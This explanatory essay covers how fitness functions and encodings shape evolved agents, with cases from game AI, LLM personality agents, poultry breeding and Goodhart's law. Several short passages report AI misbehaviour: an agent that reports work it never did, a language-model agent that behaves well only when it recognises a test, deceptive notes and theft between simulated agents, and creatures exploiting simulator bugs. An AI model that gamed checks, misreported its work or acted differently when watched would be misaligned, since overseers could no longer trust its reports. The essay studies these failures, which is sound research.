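# Evolving agent behaviour traits: how the fitness function shapes the best individual

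## How agents are bred for their behaviour

In evolutionary search, a researcher looks for good designs by starting with a varied population of candidates, scoring each one, copying the high scorers more than the low scorers, and making small random changes to the copies. The researcher then repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations. Here the candidates are agents, which are programs that act in an environment. An agent might be an enemy in a video game, a player in a bargaining game, or a language model (a program that learned from large amounts of text to write more of it) playing a character.

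At the end of a run, the researcher usually reports the best individual, which some papers call the champion. Both terms mean only that this agent had the highest recorded score. The researcher may have wanted an agent that was cooperative, honest, or played like a human, but somebody had to choose a number to stand in for that trait, and the search used only that number.

The target concept is the quality the researcher wants to find or study. The fitness function is the rule that turns an agent's behaviour into a score, and that score is the agent's fitness. A mismatch between the target concept and the fitness function is the most obvious cause of a misleading winner, but not the only one, because every other step of the search also affects the result.

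### One generation, step by step

In *EvolvingBehavior*, Partlan, Soto and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that runs the whole cycle for game developers who want better computer-controlled characters. They tried it on the zombies in a 3D survival game. The work is a good example because it includes nearly all the standard parts.

Each agent has a **genome**, the inherited description of its traits. A genome can be a list of numbers, text, code, or a response table that lists a move for every situation (the traditional format in prisoner's dilemma research). The zombies' genome is a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that game engines use to control characters.

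To evaluate the agents, the program puts them into the environment and lets them act. While the zombies chase simulated players around a map, the game tallies whatever the developer has chosen to measure for each zombie.

**Fitness.** When the simulation stops, the tool combines the tallies into one number. By default this is a weighted sum, F = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …, where each m is a measurement and each w is a weight that the developer sets. Developers can also subtract a penalty for the size of the tree, since evolved trees tend to fill up with useless branches. Partlan and colleagues think calculating fitness is perhaps the most critical step in the system. In their example, the designer wants a zombie that attacks with no regard for its own safety, but the fitness function rewards staying alive. The search will then produce a cautious zombie, which has the highest fitness but is no use to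 the designer.

In **tournament selection**, the program chooses a parent by drawing k agents at random and letting the highest scorer reproduce. Partlan and colleagues set k, the tournament size, to 4. Raising k increases the selection pressure, which is how strongly reproduction favours high scorers. Fitness has no effect when k = 1, but when k is large a mediocre agent rarely reproduces, because its group usually contains a higher scorer.

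The child starts as an exact copy of one parent. Crossover may then swap one of its branches for a branch from a second parent. Mutation randomly adds, deletes or replaces a node in the tree, or slightly changes a number inside one. The mutation rate is how often an inherited trait changes, and the step size is how much it changes. For numbers inside the zombies' trees, the step size was random, with a standard deviation of 10% of the current value.

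Children replace most of the old generation, but the tool uses elitism, copying the top few percent of agents unchanged into the new one. Copying them keeps a bad mutation from wiping out a good design, but it also protects agents that scored well by luck.

The cycle repeats until the researcher stops it and picks the agent with the highest score. This choice is one more act of selection, made after breeding has ended.

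This cycle can mislead in several ways. The same zombie will score differently if it is tested again, because the players will move differently. This variation is called evaluation noise. It leads to the winner's curse: the agent with the highest of many noisy scores tends to have been lucky as well as good, so the winning score is too high on average. A trait can also become common without raising the score. In drift, it spreads by chance, as a surname can take over a small village. In hitchhiking, it spreads because agents inherit it together with another trait that does raise the score.

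An artefact is a feature of the best individual that comes from the scoring or the search settings and is not evidence about the target concept. The cautious zombie's caution is an example. A common way to look for artefacts is held-out evaluation, which scores the agent on tasks or measures that were not used to select it. Partlan and colleagues partly did this by comparing their evolved trees with trees that researchers had designed by hand. The evolved trees were clearly more similar to the hand-designed trees than randomly grown trees were.

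### Traits as numbers

The simplest genome is a short list of numbers that feed directly into an equation. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, used one to study people's tendency in learning experiments to repeat earlier choices more often than the results justify. One explanation is positivity bias, which means learning more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones. Another is perseveration, which means repeating a choice simply because one made it before. Hoxha and colleagues wanted to know whether either tendency is advantageous.

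Their agents played a two-armed bandit, a game with two options that pay off with different, unknown probabilities. An agent keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and a trace C of how often it has recently chosen that option. It then picks option A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B))).

A large β makes the agent follow its value estimates closely. A positive φ makes it repeat its choices, and a negative φ makes it switch. After each result, the agent moves its estimate for the chosen option by a fraction of the surprise. The fraction is α₊ if the result was better than expected and α₋ if it was worse, so an agent has a positivity bias when α₊ > α₋. The genome consists of these four numbers and a fifth, τ, which sets how fast the trace changes.

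An agent's fitness was its accuracy, the share of 160 trials on which it chose the better option. Each generation, the program ranked 1,000 agents, removed the bottom 50, duplicated the top 50, and kept one copy of each of the other 900, so selection was fairly weak. It ran for 200 generations without tournaments or crossover. Variation came either from a random starting population or from small mutations in 5% of the survivors.

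Hoxha and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and reported how often the population ended up with each bias. With options that gave a reward 25% and 75% of the time, positivity bias evolved in every run from every starting point. Perseveration depended on where the population began. It appeared in 100% of runs from two of the starting points, in 64% from another, in 36% from random starts, and in none when the population already had a positivity bias. A researcher who ran the search once and described only the best individual could therefore have concluded either that perseveration is adaptive or that it isn't.

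Even the sturdier result, the positivity bias, depended on the mix of bandit environments. When the options gave a reward 45% and 95% of the time, only 36% of runs produced the bias. When the better option switched 31 times within the 160 trials, none did. Hoxha and colleagues explain that it usually helps to learn more from whichever outcome is rare, and that in a fast-changing environment a bad result is a useful warning. The positivity bias returned when they pooled all nine changeable environments into one test. Only three of the nine changed very fast, and accuracy is higher in the calmer ones, so the calmer ones had the most influence on the score.

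The great advantage of this encoding is that a gene's name always matches its effect, because the equation determines what a parameter such as α₊ does. The drawback is that an agent can only show behaviour that five numbers can express. In one environment the options swapped at fixed intervals, seven times in all, and φ evolved to an average of about −17, close to its lower limit of −20. A sensible player would count trials there, but these agents can't. The strongly negative φ produces an urge to switch that builds up with repetition, which may be the closest substitute for counting that the genome allows.

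### Traits as text

In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) made each agent's genome an English sentence of about ten words describing a personality. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each gets 4 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

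Suzuki and Arita used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to turn each personality sentence into a strategy. They had the model choose a move as a person with that personality for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, and the agent then played from the resulting table of 16 moves. Thirty agents met in a round robin of 20-round games, in which each intended move had a 5% chance of flipping. An agent's fitness was its average payoff. Instead of tournament selection, they used roulette-wheel selection, where an agent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. Mutation occurred 5% of the time, and the language model carried it out by rephrasing the sentence in a more cooperative or more selfish direction, chosen at random.

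Over 15 trials of 1,000 generations, agents cooperated in 31% of moves on average. Populations mostly defected for long stretches, which cooperative personalities occasionally interrupted. In the trial that Suzuki and Arita describe in detail, cooperation stayed near 5% for much of the first 300 generations, rose to about 75% around generation 850, and fell to 15% about 50 generations later.

They also ran a control in which the table of moves was itself the genome and mutation flipped one or two moves at a time. Cooperation averaged 50%. The payoffs were the same, and so was the quantity that selection rewarded. Anybody who wanted to know how cooperative evolved agents are would have got two quite different answers, depending on how the experimenter wrote down the genes. (The control changed the mutation method along with the encoding, so the experiment can't tell how much each contributed.)

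One reason to distrust the translation step is that it is partly random. When Suzuki and Arita translated each of seven starting sentences 50 times, the most selfish sentence gave about 10% cooperative moves and the most cooperative about 70%, both fairly consistently, but the sentences in between gave more variable results. In the evolutionary runs, the program translated each distinct sentence only once and kept the result, so the strategy assigned to a middling personality was partly due to chance and stayed fixed for the rest of the run.

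The full prompt for the translation, which Suzuki and Arita (2023) print in the preprint of the same title, also gives the player the goal of maximising its own money regardless of what the other player gets. Every personality in the experiment, however warm, was combined with that goal.

Different sentences can also produce the same behaviour. The 2024 paper gives identical tables for "Values collaboration for personal gain and growth" and "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs." Unless this is a printing error, selection could not favour one over the other, and chance determined which became common.

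Suzuki and Arita compared the words in agents' genes with the agents' behaviour and found that they mostly matched. Agents with "gently" or "harmony" in their genes cooperated a lot, while those with "trampling" did not. "Caring" was an exception. Agents with that word in their genes defected against a cooperator in about 25% of rounds, among the highest rates for any common word, and "caring" was also among the five words with the highest average fitness. One such gene describes somebody who puts personal growth and recognition first while genuinely caring about others' feelings. The word may have had no effect and just appeared in the same sentence as the self-interest, but a reader couldn't tell that from the winning sentence alone.

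### Named trait scales

Between bare numbers and free text there is a popular compromise: numbers with the names of personality traits attached. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, puts language-model agents on a grid where they look for food, talk, leave each other notes, steal energy, reproduce and die. Each agent carries eight traits:

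| Trait | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | calculating, status-seeking | sincere, modest, fair-minded |
| Neuroticism | calm, resilient | sensitive, cautious, easily worried |
| Extraversion | quiet, reserved | sociable, energetic |
| Agreeableness | critical, aggressive | forgiving, patient |
| Conscientiousness | spontaneous, disorganised | disciplined, orderly |
| Openness | conventional, routine-oriented | curious, imaginative |
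| Dominance | submissive, accommodating | assertive, controlling |
| Fertility | low reproductive drive | strong reproductive drive |

The first seven traits range from −1 to 1, and fertility ranges from 0.5 to 1. When an agent reproduces, each trait has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. There is no fitness function. An agent leaves descendants only if it finds enough food and decides to spend 50 units of energy on a child.

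Traits affect behaviour through text, not an equation. The program pastes the eight numbers, with their descriptions, into the text that the language model reads before every move. A gene for honesty is therefore a line containing the word "honesty" and a number, and its effect depends on how the model interprets that line. The scale comes from a dimension that personality psychologists call Honesty-Humility, so it measures modesty and fairness against calculation and status-seeking, more than truthfulness.

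One of the sample agents in *TerraLingua* has an honesty value of 0.198, slightly towards the sincere and fair-minded end, yet it takes 10 units of energy from a neighbour on its first move and 20 more on its second. One agent proves little, and this one's very low agreeableness and high dominance may well explain the thefts, but its honesty score alone would have misled a reader about how it behaves.

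The final value of such a gene is weak evidence even about selection. With these settings, mutation shifts a trait by about 0.3 × √(5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47 over five births in a single family line, on a scale two units long, whether or not the trait affects anything. Fertility is different because its line in the prompt describes a desire to reproduce, and agents leave descendants by reproducing. If the most fertile founder happens to be honest, honesty will spread along with fertility for a while.

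In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) prompted three OpenAI models with scores on five standard personality traits, set one trait at a time to its minimum or maximum, and had the models play the prisoner's dilemma against fixed opponents. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. At its lowest setting, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with an opponent that always did. The effect of a given score also varied by model, with high agreeableness doing more to make the older models cooperate with opponents that exploited them. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a trait score biases behaviour but doesn't determine it.

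*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' self-reported traits do not reliably predict their behaviour. Giving a model a persona shifted its self-descriptions as intended but had little or no consistent effect on its actions.

Both results can be right. In a prisoner's dilemma, "agreeable" almost names the move, so the model has little to interpret. Most labels are further from the behaviour they are meant to produce, as "honesty" surely is in a world of food and notes. The model's training also affects its behaviour. Conflict, deception and killing were rare in every version of *TerraLingua*, and the paper attributes this to developers training language models to be cooperative. An agent from that world might therefore behave honestly whether its honesty gene is high or low.

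### Target concept, fitness score and trait label

Each of the three projects has a quality the researchers care about, a process that decides which agents reproduce, and a name given to a gene. These are easy to confuse, especially when the same word could describe all three.

| Study | Target concept | What decided reproduction | Trait label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxha and colleagues | whether biased learning pays | share of choices on the better option | "positivity bias", meaning α₊ > α₋ |
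| Suzuki and Arita | how cooperative personalities evolve | average payoff | a sentence such as "Thrives in teamwork…" |
| *TerraLingua* | how societies and shared culture develop | survival and the choice to reproduce | a number with the name "honesty" |

In the second study, selection acted on the virtual dollars that agents earned. The agents' genes were sentences describing personalities, and a sentence spread if the agents carrying it earned well, whether it was kind or unkind. The headline of Nagoya University's press release, *Artificial intelligence can evolve into more selfish or cooperative personalities*, mentions only the personalities, which can make them seem to be what was selected for.

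The encoding limits what the best individual can reveal. If the genome is a table of moves, the best individual can show which moves earned most against the opponents it met, but not motives. If the genome has a slot named "honesty", the winner will have an honesty value however it behaves, because every agent in the population has one. Testing whether that value means anything requires a separate measure of behaviour, which the logs of *TerraLingua* could provide. In one case, an agent left a note warning that food was scarce to the south, and its recorded reasoning was that the others would stay away and leave it a clear path. Counting such deceptions for a few hundred agents and comparing the counts with their honesty values would show whether the gene predicts lying.

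## How the form of the fitness function decides which agent wins

Even if the encoding causes no trouble and every gene does exactly what its name suggests, the fitness function can still pick the wrong agent without any bugs or luck involved. A small made-up example shows why.

An agent in a team divides its effort among helping its teammates (h), checking that its help was correct (c) and announcing what it has done (a), with h + c + a = 1. The target concept is reliable help, which needs both helping and checking, because unchecked help is unreliable and checking alone helps nobody. One way to write this is T = 4hc, where the factor of 4 makes the maximum value 1. The ideal agent spends half its effort on helping and half on checking, so (h, c, a) = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

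In practice the researcher usually can't measure T, and so builds a score from things that are easy to count. A weighted sum is the obvious choice, and it is the default in the zombie tool of Partlan and colleagues. Say the researcher picks

F = 0.40h + 0.35c + 0.25a.

The ideal agent loses under these weights, although they look sensible. Helping counts most, checking nearly as much, and announcing least. The ideal agent scores 0.375, but an agent that only helps, (1, 0, 0), wins with 0.40 even though its T is 0.

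Moving one percent of the agent's effort from checking to helping always gains 0.0040 and loses 0.0035, however little checking is left, so the search keeps moving effort until the agent does no checking. With a weighted sum and a fixed budget, the winner puts all its effort into the activity with the largest weight. Changing the weights doesn't fix this. The ideal agent can score as high as both the pure helper and the pure checker only if helping and checking have equal weights, and then every mixture of the two, including the pure helper, gets the same score.

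If the weights change to 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31, none of them moves by more than 0.07, but the winner becomes (0, 1, 0), an agent that only checks. T is still 0. One researcher could report that evolution favours helpfulness and another that it favours vigilance, only because their weights differ by a few hundredths.

A quick check of the score would not have caught the problem either. If every possible split of effort is equally likely, the correlation between F (with the original weights) and T is about 0.69, which most people would consider pretty good for a proxy. The search also looks healthy for most of the run. An agent that starts by splitting its effort equally has T = 0.44. If it always moves in the direction that raises F fastest, it first gives up announcing, which takes it to (0.6, 0.4, 0), where F = 0.38 and T = 0.96. It then gives up checking, which adds the final 0.02 to F but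 eliminates all of the reliable help.

### Products, thresholds and budgets

Multiplying the traits instead of adding them gives different winners, because a trait close to zero now drags the whole score down.

| Fitness function | Winner (h, c, a) | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40h + 0.35c + 0.25a | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.33h + 0.36c + 0.31a | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| h × c × a | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.44 |
| h^0.40 × c^0.35 × a^0.25 | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.56 |
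| The original sum, but zero unless h and c are both at least 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.84 |
| The original sum, with no credit for any share above 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| h × c | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

When the fitness function is a product with the weights as exponents, the winning agent divides its effort in exact proportion to the weights. A small error in the weights therefore changes the winner only slightly, instead of flipping it from one extreme to the other. With exponents of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31, T is 0.48, slightly worse than 0.56.

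Products have their own drawback in that they make every factor compulsory. If the researcher multiplies all three traits, the winning agent spends a third of its time on announcements, because an agent that never announces scores zero. The product hc avoids this, but choosing it required the researcher to know the target concept already, since hc is just T divided by 4.

A threshold is a cruder way to prevent the loss of a trait. The winner only just meets the threshold for the trait with the smaller weight, so a stricter threshold gives a better winner but leaves fewer agents to start from. If both helping and checking must reach 0.3, 16% of randomly chosen agents qualify. If both must reach 0.45, the winner has T = 0.99, but only 1% of random agents qualify, and the rest all score zero, so selection cannot rank them.

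All of this depends on the agent having a limited budget, which can be easy to overlook. An agent has only so many turns in a game or words in a reply, so doing more of one rewarded activity leaves less room for another. Without that limit, the original sum would select an agent that helps, checks and announces as much as possible, and that would be an acceptable result.

A fitness function that adds up several terms also sets how much each is worth relative to the others. O'Connor, Lee and Parker (2025), in *NeuroPAL*, evolved agents to play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Their score gave a weight of 10 to buildings constructed, 100 to enemy army units killed, 100 to a victory value W, and 1,000 each to enemy buildings destroyed and army units produced. If W is 1 for a win, then winning the game adds only as much to the score as killing one enemy unit. The score still roughly rewarded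 winning play, because a player wins StarCraft by destroying the enemy's buildings, and the agents did learn some strategies that expert humans use. But O'Connor and colleagues worried that the agents would favour quick points over longer-term plans, so they added another term, worth up to 500 points, for keeping many actions available.

### An agent's own score or its lead over an opponent

A fitness function can reward an agent for its own results or for how far it finishes ahead of another agent. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) encountered this difference when they tried to evolve a saboteur.

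Their agents were language models in two teams of three, Blue and Red. The genome was a team's constitution, a short list of plain-English rules in order of priority. Despite the paper's title, the failure happened in its second environment, an 8×8 grid world where agents gather wood, stone and gems for their own team's building projects and can also attack or steal. Red's starting constitution put sabotage of the other team first. Blue kept a fixed cooperative constitution from earlier work. Red's fitness was

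S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where P is progress on the team's own projects, V is the share of the team that survives, and C is the rate of aggression against its own teammates.

Red was assigned the role of saboteur, but damage to Blue adds nothing to Red's score, and the best Red individual was a builder. Over 30 generations, Red learned to gather resources for its own projects, which raised its score from 0.483 to a peak of 0.602. The score then stayed between 0.49 and 0.60. Blue's score stayed between 0.65 and 0.73 throughout. The correlation between the two scores was +0.088, whereas a real fight should have made it clearly negative.

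Kumar and colleagues then changed the fitness to Red's score minus Blue's. In the generations they list, Blue's score fell as low as 0.54. Red's score was between 0.21 and 0.46, lower than before, so Red was giving up some of its own score to lower Blue's. Red still never took the lead, and finished 0.27 behind on average.

A fitness function that rewards the lead over an opponent can also favour a weaker agent. An agent that scores 0.2 against an opponent's 0 has a bigger lead than one that scores 0.7 against 0.6. When both teams evolved for the lead, Red was ahead by 0.19 in generation 26 with a score of about −0.02, because Blue's was −0.22. The builders would have been a better choice for anyone who wanted a competent team.

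In the public goods game, each agent's score already depends on what the others do. Each of six agents decides how much to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and splits equally, and agents can pay to punish each other. When each team evolved for its own score, Blue's cooperators rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's free-riders from 0.177 to 0.782. When Red evolved only to lower Blue's score, Blue averaged 0.198. Red's starting rules also differed between these runs, but the gap is so large that the fitness function probably explains most of it.

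Kumar and colleagues interpret the tie at about 0.78 as an equilibrium, partly because it appeared again with three other multipliers. There may be a duller explanation. Nobody can die in this game, so V is always 1, and the formula as printed allows a maximum score of 0.8. Two teams at 0.78 could be level simply because neither has much left to gain. (The paper also lists a score of 0.823, which the printed formula doesn't allow, so the actual code may differ.)

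These are mostly single runs that scored each constitution on only two games, and chance in the scores clearly affected the results. In the grid world, a Red team that evolved only to lower Blue's score peaked at a fitness of 0.871 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30. With five games per score, it finished at 0.825. A hand-written program of about 20 lines, which walks up to the nearest opponent and attacks, scored a perfect 1.0.

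### Scores against current rivals

Many researchers score agents by how well they do against the rest of the current population, as Suzuki and Arita did with the personalities in their study. An agent's fitness can then change a lot without any change in the agent. For example, an agent that always defects does very well among cooperators and badly among other defectors.

The bigger problem is that such a score can't show whether the agents are getting better. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) point out in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* that if every agent improves, all of them still face one another, so the average may not change. If the two players' scores in a game always add up to 1, a population that plays itself has an average fitness of exactly 0.5, whether its agents are beginners or experts, and even if they are getting worse. The arms race between Red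 and Blue has the same problem. Red's lead averaged −0.005 over 30 generations, which on its own is consistent with both teams improving, both declining, or both cycling through the same strategies.

When fitness depends on the opponents in the population, which individual is best can change as the population changes. In rock-paper-scissors, rock scores highest when most of the population plays scissors, but not once paper becomes common. The final best individual's high score may just reflect which opponents were present when the researcher stopped the run.

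Chong and colleagues therefore also test each generation against a panel of opponents that they fix at the start and that does not evolve. Results against this panel don't affect which agents reproduce, so they provide an independent measure of performance.

Even the average score against the panel can overstate progress, because it can rise when selection removes the worst starting agents and keeps the best without producing anything new. Chong and colleagues count a run as progress only if the final population's average is higher than the score of the best starting agent, which elimination alone can't achieve. Their agents were prompts for a language model that negotiates over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. No run met this standard when the program made new agents by rewriting a whole prompt, but every run did when it kept the parent's prompt and added short rules taken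 from a rival's play.

### Credit for the individual or for the group

Animal breeders have run this kind of search for much longer than computer scientists, and one of their experiments is a good test of who should get credit for a score. Laying hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill each other, so a hen's egg count depends on her cage mates as well as her own genes.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each sire family (hens with the same father) from a line of White Leghorns in one cage and selected or rejected the family as a whole. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments, reports nine birds per cage. Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages for comparison.

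| Group-selected hens in shared cages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The mortality figures are for generations 2 and 6, and most of the improvement in survival came by generation 3. By the end, mortality in the crowded cages was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone.

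The egg yield is roughly days survived times eggs per day (348 × 0.68 ≈ 237). Most of the gain came from longer survival, because Muir had bred hens that didn't kill each other. If the hens had kept dying as early as before, the better laying rate would have raised the yield only to about 115 eggs.

The comparison line in that table was unselected, so the figures don't show what happens when a breeder picks the best individual layers. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) summarise work in which individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. The birds also pecked each other's feathers heavily and laid fewer eggs over the year. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which uses the hens to argue for judging scientists by their teams, adds that the most productive hens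 in a coop are also the nastiest. That would explain the result, though a breeder can get the same result even if only some of the top layers are bullies.

The quail experiment is a cleaner test of what grouping does. Muir and colleagues bred two lines for body weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method to rank individual birds. One line lived with relatives, 16 to a cage, and the other lived with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection among relatives and by 0.13 grams among unrelated birds, and mortality was 6.6% and 8.5% respectively. When relatives share a cage, a bird with genes for aggression tends to suffer from the same genes in its neighbours. This worsens its family's record, so changing the grouping alone changed what the researchers were selecting for.

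*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier quail experiment that changed the score instead. Selecting birds only for their genes' effect on their own weight did not increase weight and led to more deaths. Selecting for the effects on cage mates as well produced heavier birds.

Group credit can favour evolved agents that perform poorly alone. In the team example, suppose a pair of agents is scored by the reliable help they produce together, using the average of their efforts. An agent that only helps and an agent that only checks make a perfect pair, with T = 1, but each has T = 0 alone. A researcher who takes the best individual from the best team and reports it as reliably helpful would therefore be wrong, even though the team is reliably helpful. Group credit can also reward an agent that contributes little to a good team.

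Selecting whole families also leaves breeders with fewer families to breed from, which leads to inbreeding. Muir and colleagues estimate from their quail data that putting 20% of the weight on the group's performance would give nearly the best possible results, so a researcher may not have to choose between the two extremes.

### A well-behaved score for the wrong thing

Search works best when similar agents have similar scores, because a small improvement then points towards larger ones. In *The Gopher Grounds*, Kamath, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used very simple machines to test whether a score with this structure is always at least somewhat useful.

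Kamath and colleagues evolved traps for virtual gophers. A trap is a small grid with nine free tiles, each of which can hold a piece of wire, a laser or nothing. Its lethality is the probability that it kills a gopher that enters. Its coherence is the number of properly matched connections between neighbouring parts, divided by the number of parts. They ran the search 1,000 times for each fitness function, with 20 traps evolving over 10,000 generations, and kept the best trap from each run.

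One fitness function compared each trap, tile by tile, with a target trap drawn at random. This score has plenty of structure, since changing one tile changes it only slightly, but it is unrelated to lethality or coherence. The winning traps were no more lethal or coherent than traps picked at random. A fitness function that assigned random scores did equally well.

Selecting for lethality typically produced a maximally lethal trap within about 100 generations, but the winners were about as coherent as random traps. Selecting for coherence did little for lethality. A high score on one quality therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even when the two are related, as they are here. A laser can't fire unless it is properly connected to the sensor, but two lasers right beside the entrance are enough to kill, so the rest of the trap can be incoherent.

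Kamath and colleagues also tried rewarding lethality and coherence together, with a formula that penalised any large gap between them and a selection method that favoured traps ahead on both. The results still leaned heavily towards lethality. This seems to be because there are tens of trillions of maximally lethal traps but only 26,733 perfectly coherent ones, and a random change to a coherent trap usually breaks a connection. Even a fitness function that gives the intended balance the highest score can produce a lopsided winner if one quality is much easier to find.

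### Goodhart's law in evolved agents

The general name for these problems is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds of failure, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The last column gives examples for evolved agents.

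| Kind | What goes wrong | In an evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score reflects the target plus something else, and selection favours both | The winner is helpful, but less so than its score suggests, because announcing earned it some of the points |
| Extremal | Score and target go together among ordinary agents but come apart among extreme ones | The winner helps all the time and never checks |
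| Causal | Score and target go together, but raising the score doesn't raise the target | Reliable agents tended to send progress reports, so the researcher rewarded reports, and the winner reports work it never did |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal games the score | A language-model agent recognises the test and behaves well only there |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives picking basketball players by height alone as an example of a regressional failure. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. The paper describes this as the easiest kind of failure to deal with, because a statistician who knows how strongly height and skill are correlated can correct for it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because data from ordinary cases, such as the 0.69 correlation in the helping example, look fine until the search moves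 beyond those cases.

A failure is adversarial only if the agent can work out something about how it is scored. A simple agent with a genome of five numbers can't do that, and mutation and selection have no goals, so the agent can't really be an adversary, however badly it misleads the researcher.

The scheme fits best when the score was informative to begin with. Red's score in the grid world never measured sabotage, and the random target never measured anything about traps. The researchers could have seen this by checking the correlation between the score and the target in an early generation, without a theory of how good measures stop working.

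### When a simple score is good enough

Every score has to simplify, though. Nobody can write down everything that matters about cooperation or honesty, and researchers use proxies because they can't measure such concepts perfectly.

Simple sums also have an advantage over products because they give partial credit. In a population of agents that only announce, (0, 0, 1), an agent that starts to help still scores zero under the product hc because it doesn't check, and an agent that starts to check scores zero because it doesn't help. Selection can't favour either change until both appear in the same agent. Under the original sum, either change raises the score on its own. A StarCraft score that counted only victories would have the same problem as the product, since it would treat all losing agents alike, including those that nearly won.

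Sometimes the simple score is the right one. Hoxha and colleagues scored their agents on accuracy, which was what they wanted to study, so there was hardly any gap between the score and the goal for the search to exploit.

The cases in between can be analysed by writing the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the quality the researcher wants and ξ is the error, and examining how G changes as M rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that selecting for high M does little damage when the errors follow a bell curve. The damage can be severe when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have a thicker tail than the quality, a higher score can go with lower quality among the top scorers. An extreme score is then more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptionally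 good agent. A scoring bug that occasionally awards a million points would have this effect.

That analysis assumed that the error has nothing to do with the quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. When quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error does, the average quality of agents that score above a high bar m is roughly

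(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If quality has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, this comes to 0.8m, so about 80% of each extra point of score is real. The correlation between score and quality among the top agents still shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the score becomes bad at ranking the best agents but selecting on it keeps improving them.

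They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when quality is low. In this case, raising the score drives quality down to its minimum, which they call strong Goodhart. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. The outcome therefore depends on both how large the errors can get and whether bad agents are the ones that get the large errors.

The helping example is strong Goodhart by this definition, even though it has no tails, since no score can exceed 0.40. As F approaches that limit, T approaches zero, because under the budget agents can reach the highest scores only by giving up checking.

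A simple score is therefore a reasonable choice when its errors are modest and unrelated to the target, when plenty of one trait can make up for a lack of another, or when the search optimizes the score only lightly. In the helping example, a researcher who stopped at F = 0.38 would have had an almost ideal agent, but could not have known from F alone when to stop. Measuring T directly for a few agents every so often would show this, and it usually takes much less work than measuring T for every agent in every generation.

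## Recorded cases of high scores that missed the aim

Researchers often find out that a score was wrong only when they watch the winner. For a long time they mostly shared these stories in person, because papers tend to describe the experiment that finally worked. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked the people involved for their accounts and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

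In one of the best-known cases, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network controlling the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and scored highly by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them a little further.

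Falling won because height alone raised the score. A 10-metre tower that topples moves its centre 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Growing taller requires no coordination, whereas a leg is useless until the joints and the network work together. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that falling over no longer added to the score.

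A revised fitness function can also miss the aim. Krcah, who built on this work, wanted creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high, and they were again very tall. Krcah watched them and found that they were long poles with a heavy head. They kicked off slightly and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

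### Wrong scores and faulty evaluators

Lehman and colleagues distinguish misspecified fitness functions from bugs in the simulator. Sims's falling towers are a case of misspecification, because the simulator worked properly and a real tower would have fallen just as fast.

Sims also tried to evolve swimmers, but the simulator was flawed. It calculated movement in small time steps, using a simple approximation whose errors built up when something moved quickly. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very fast, and the errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

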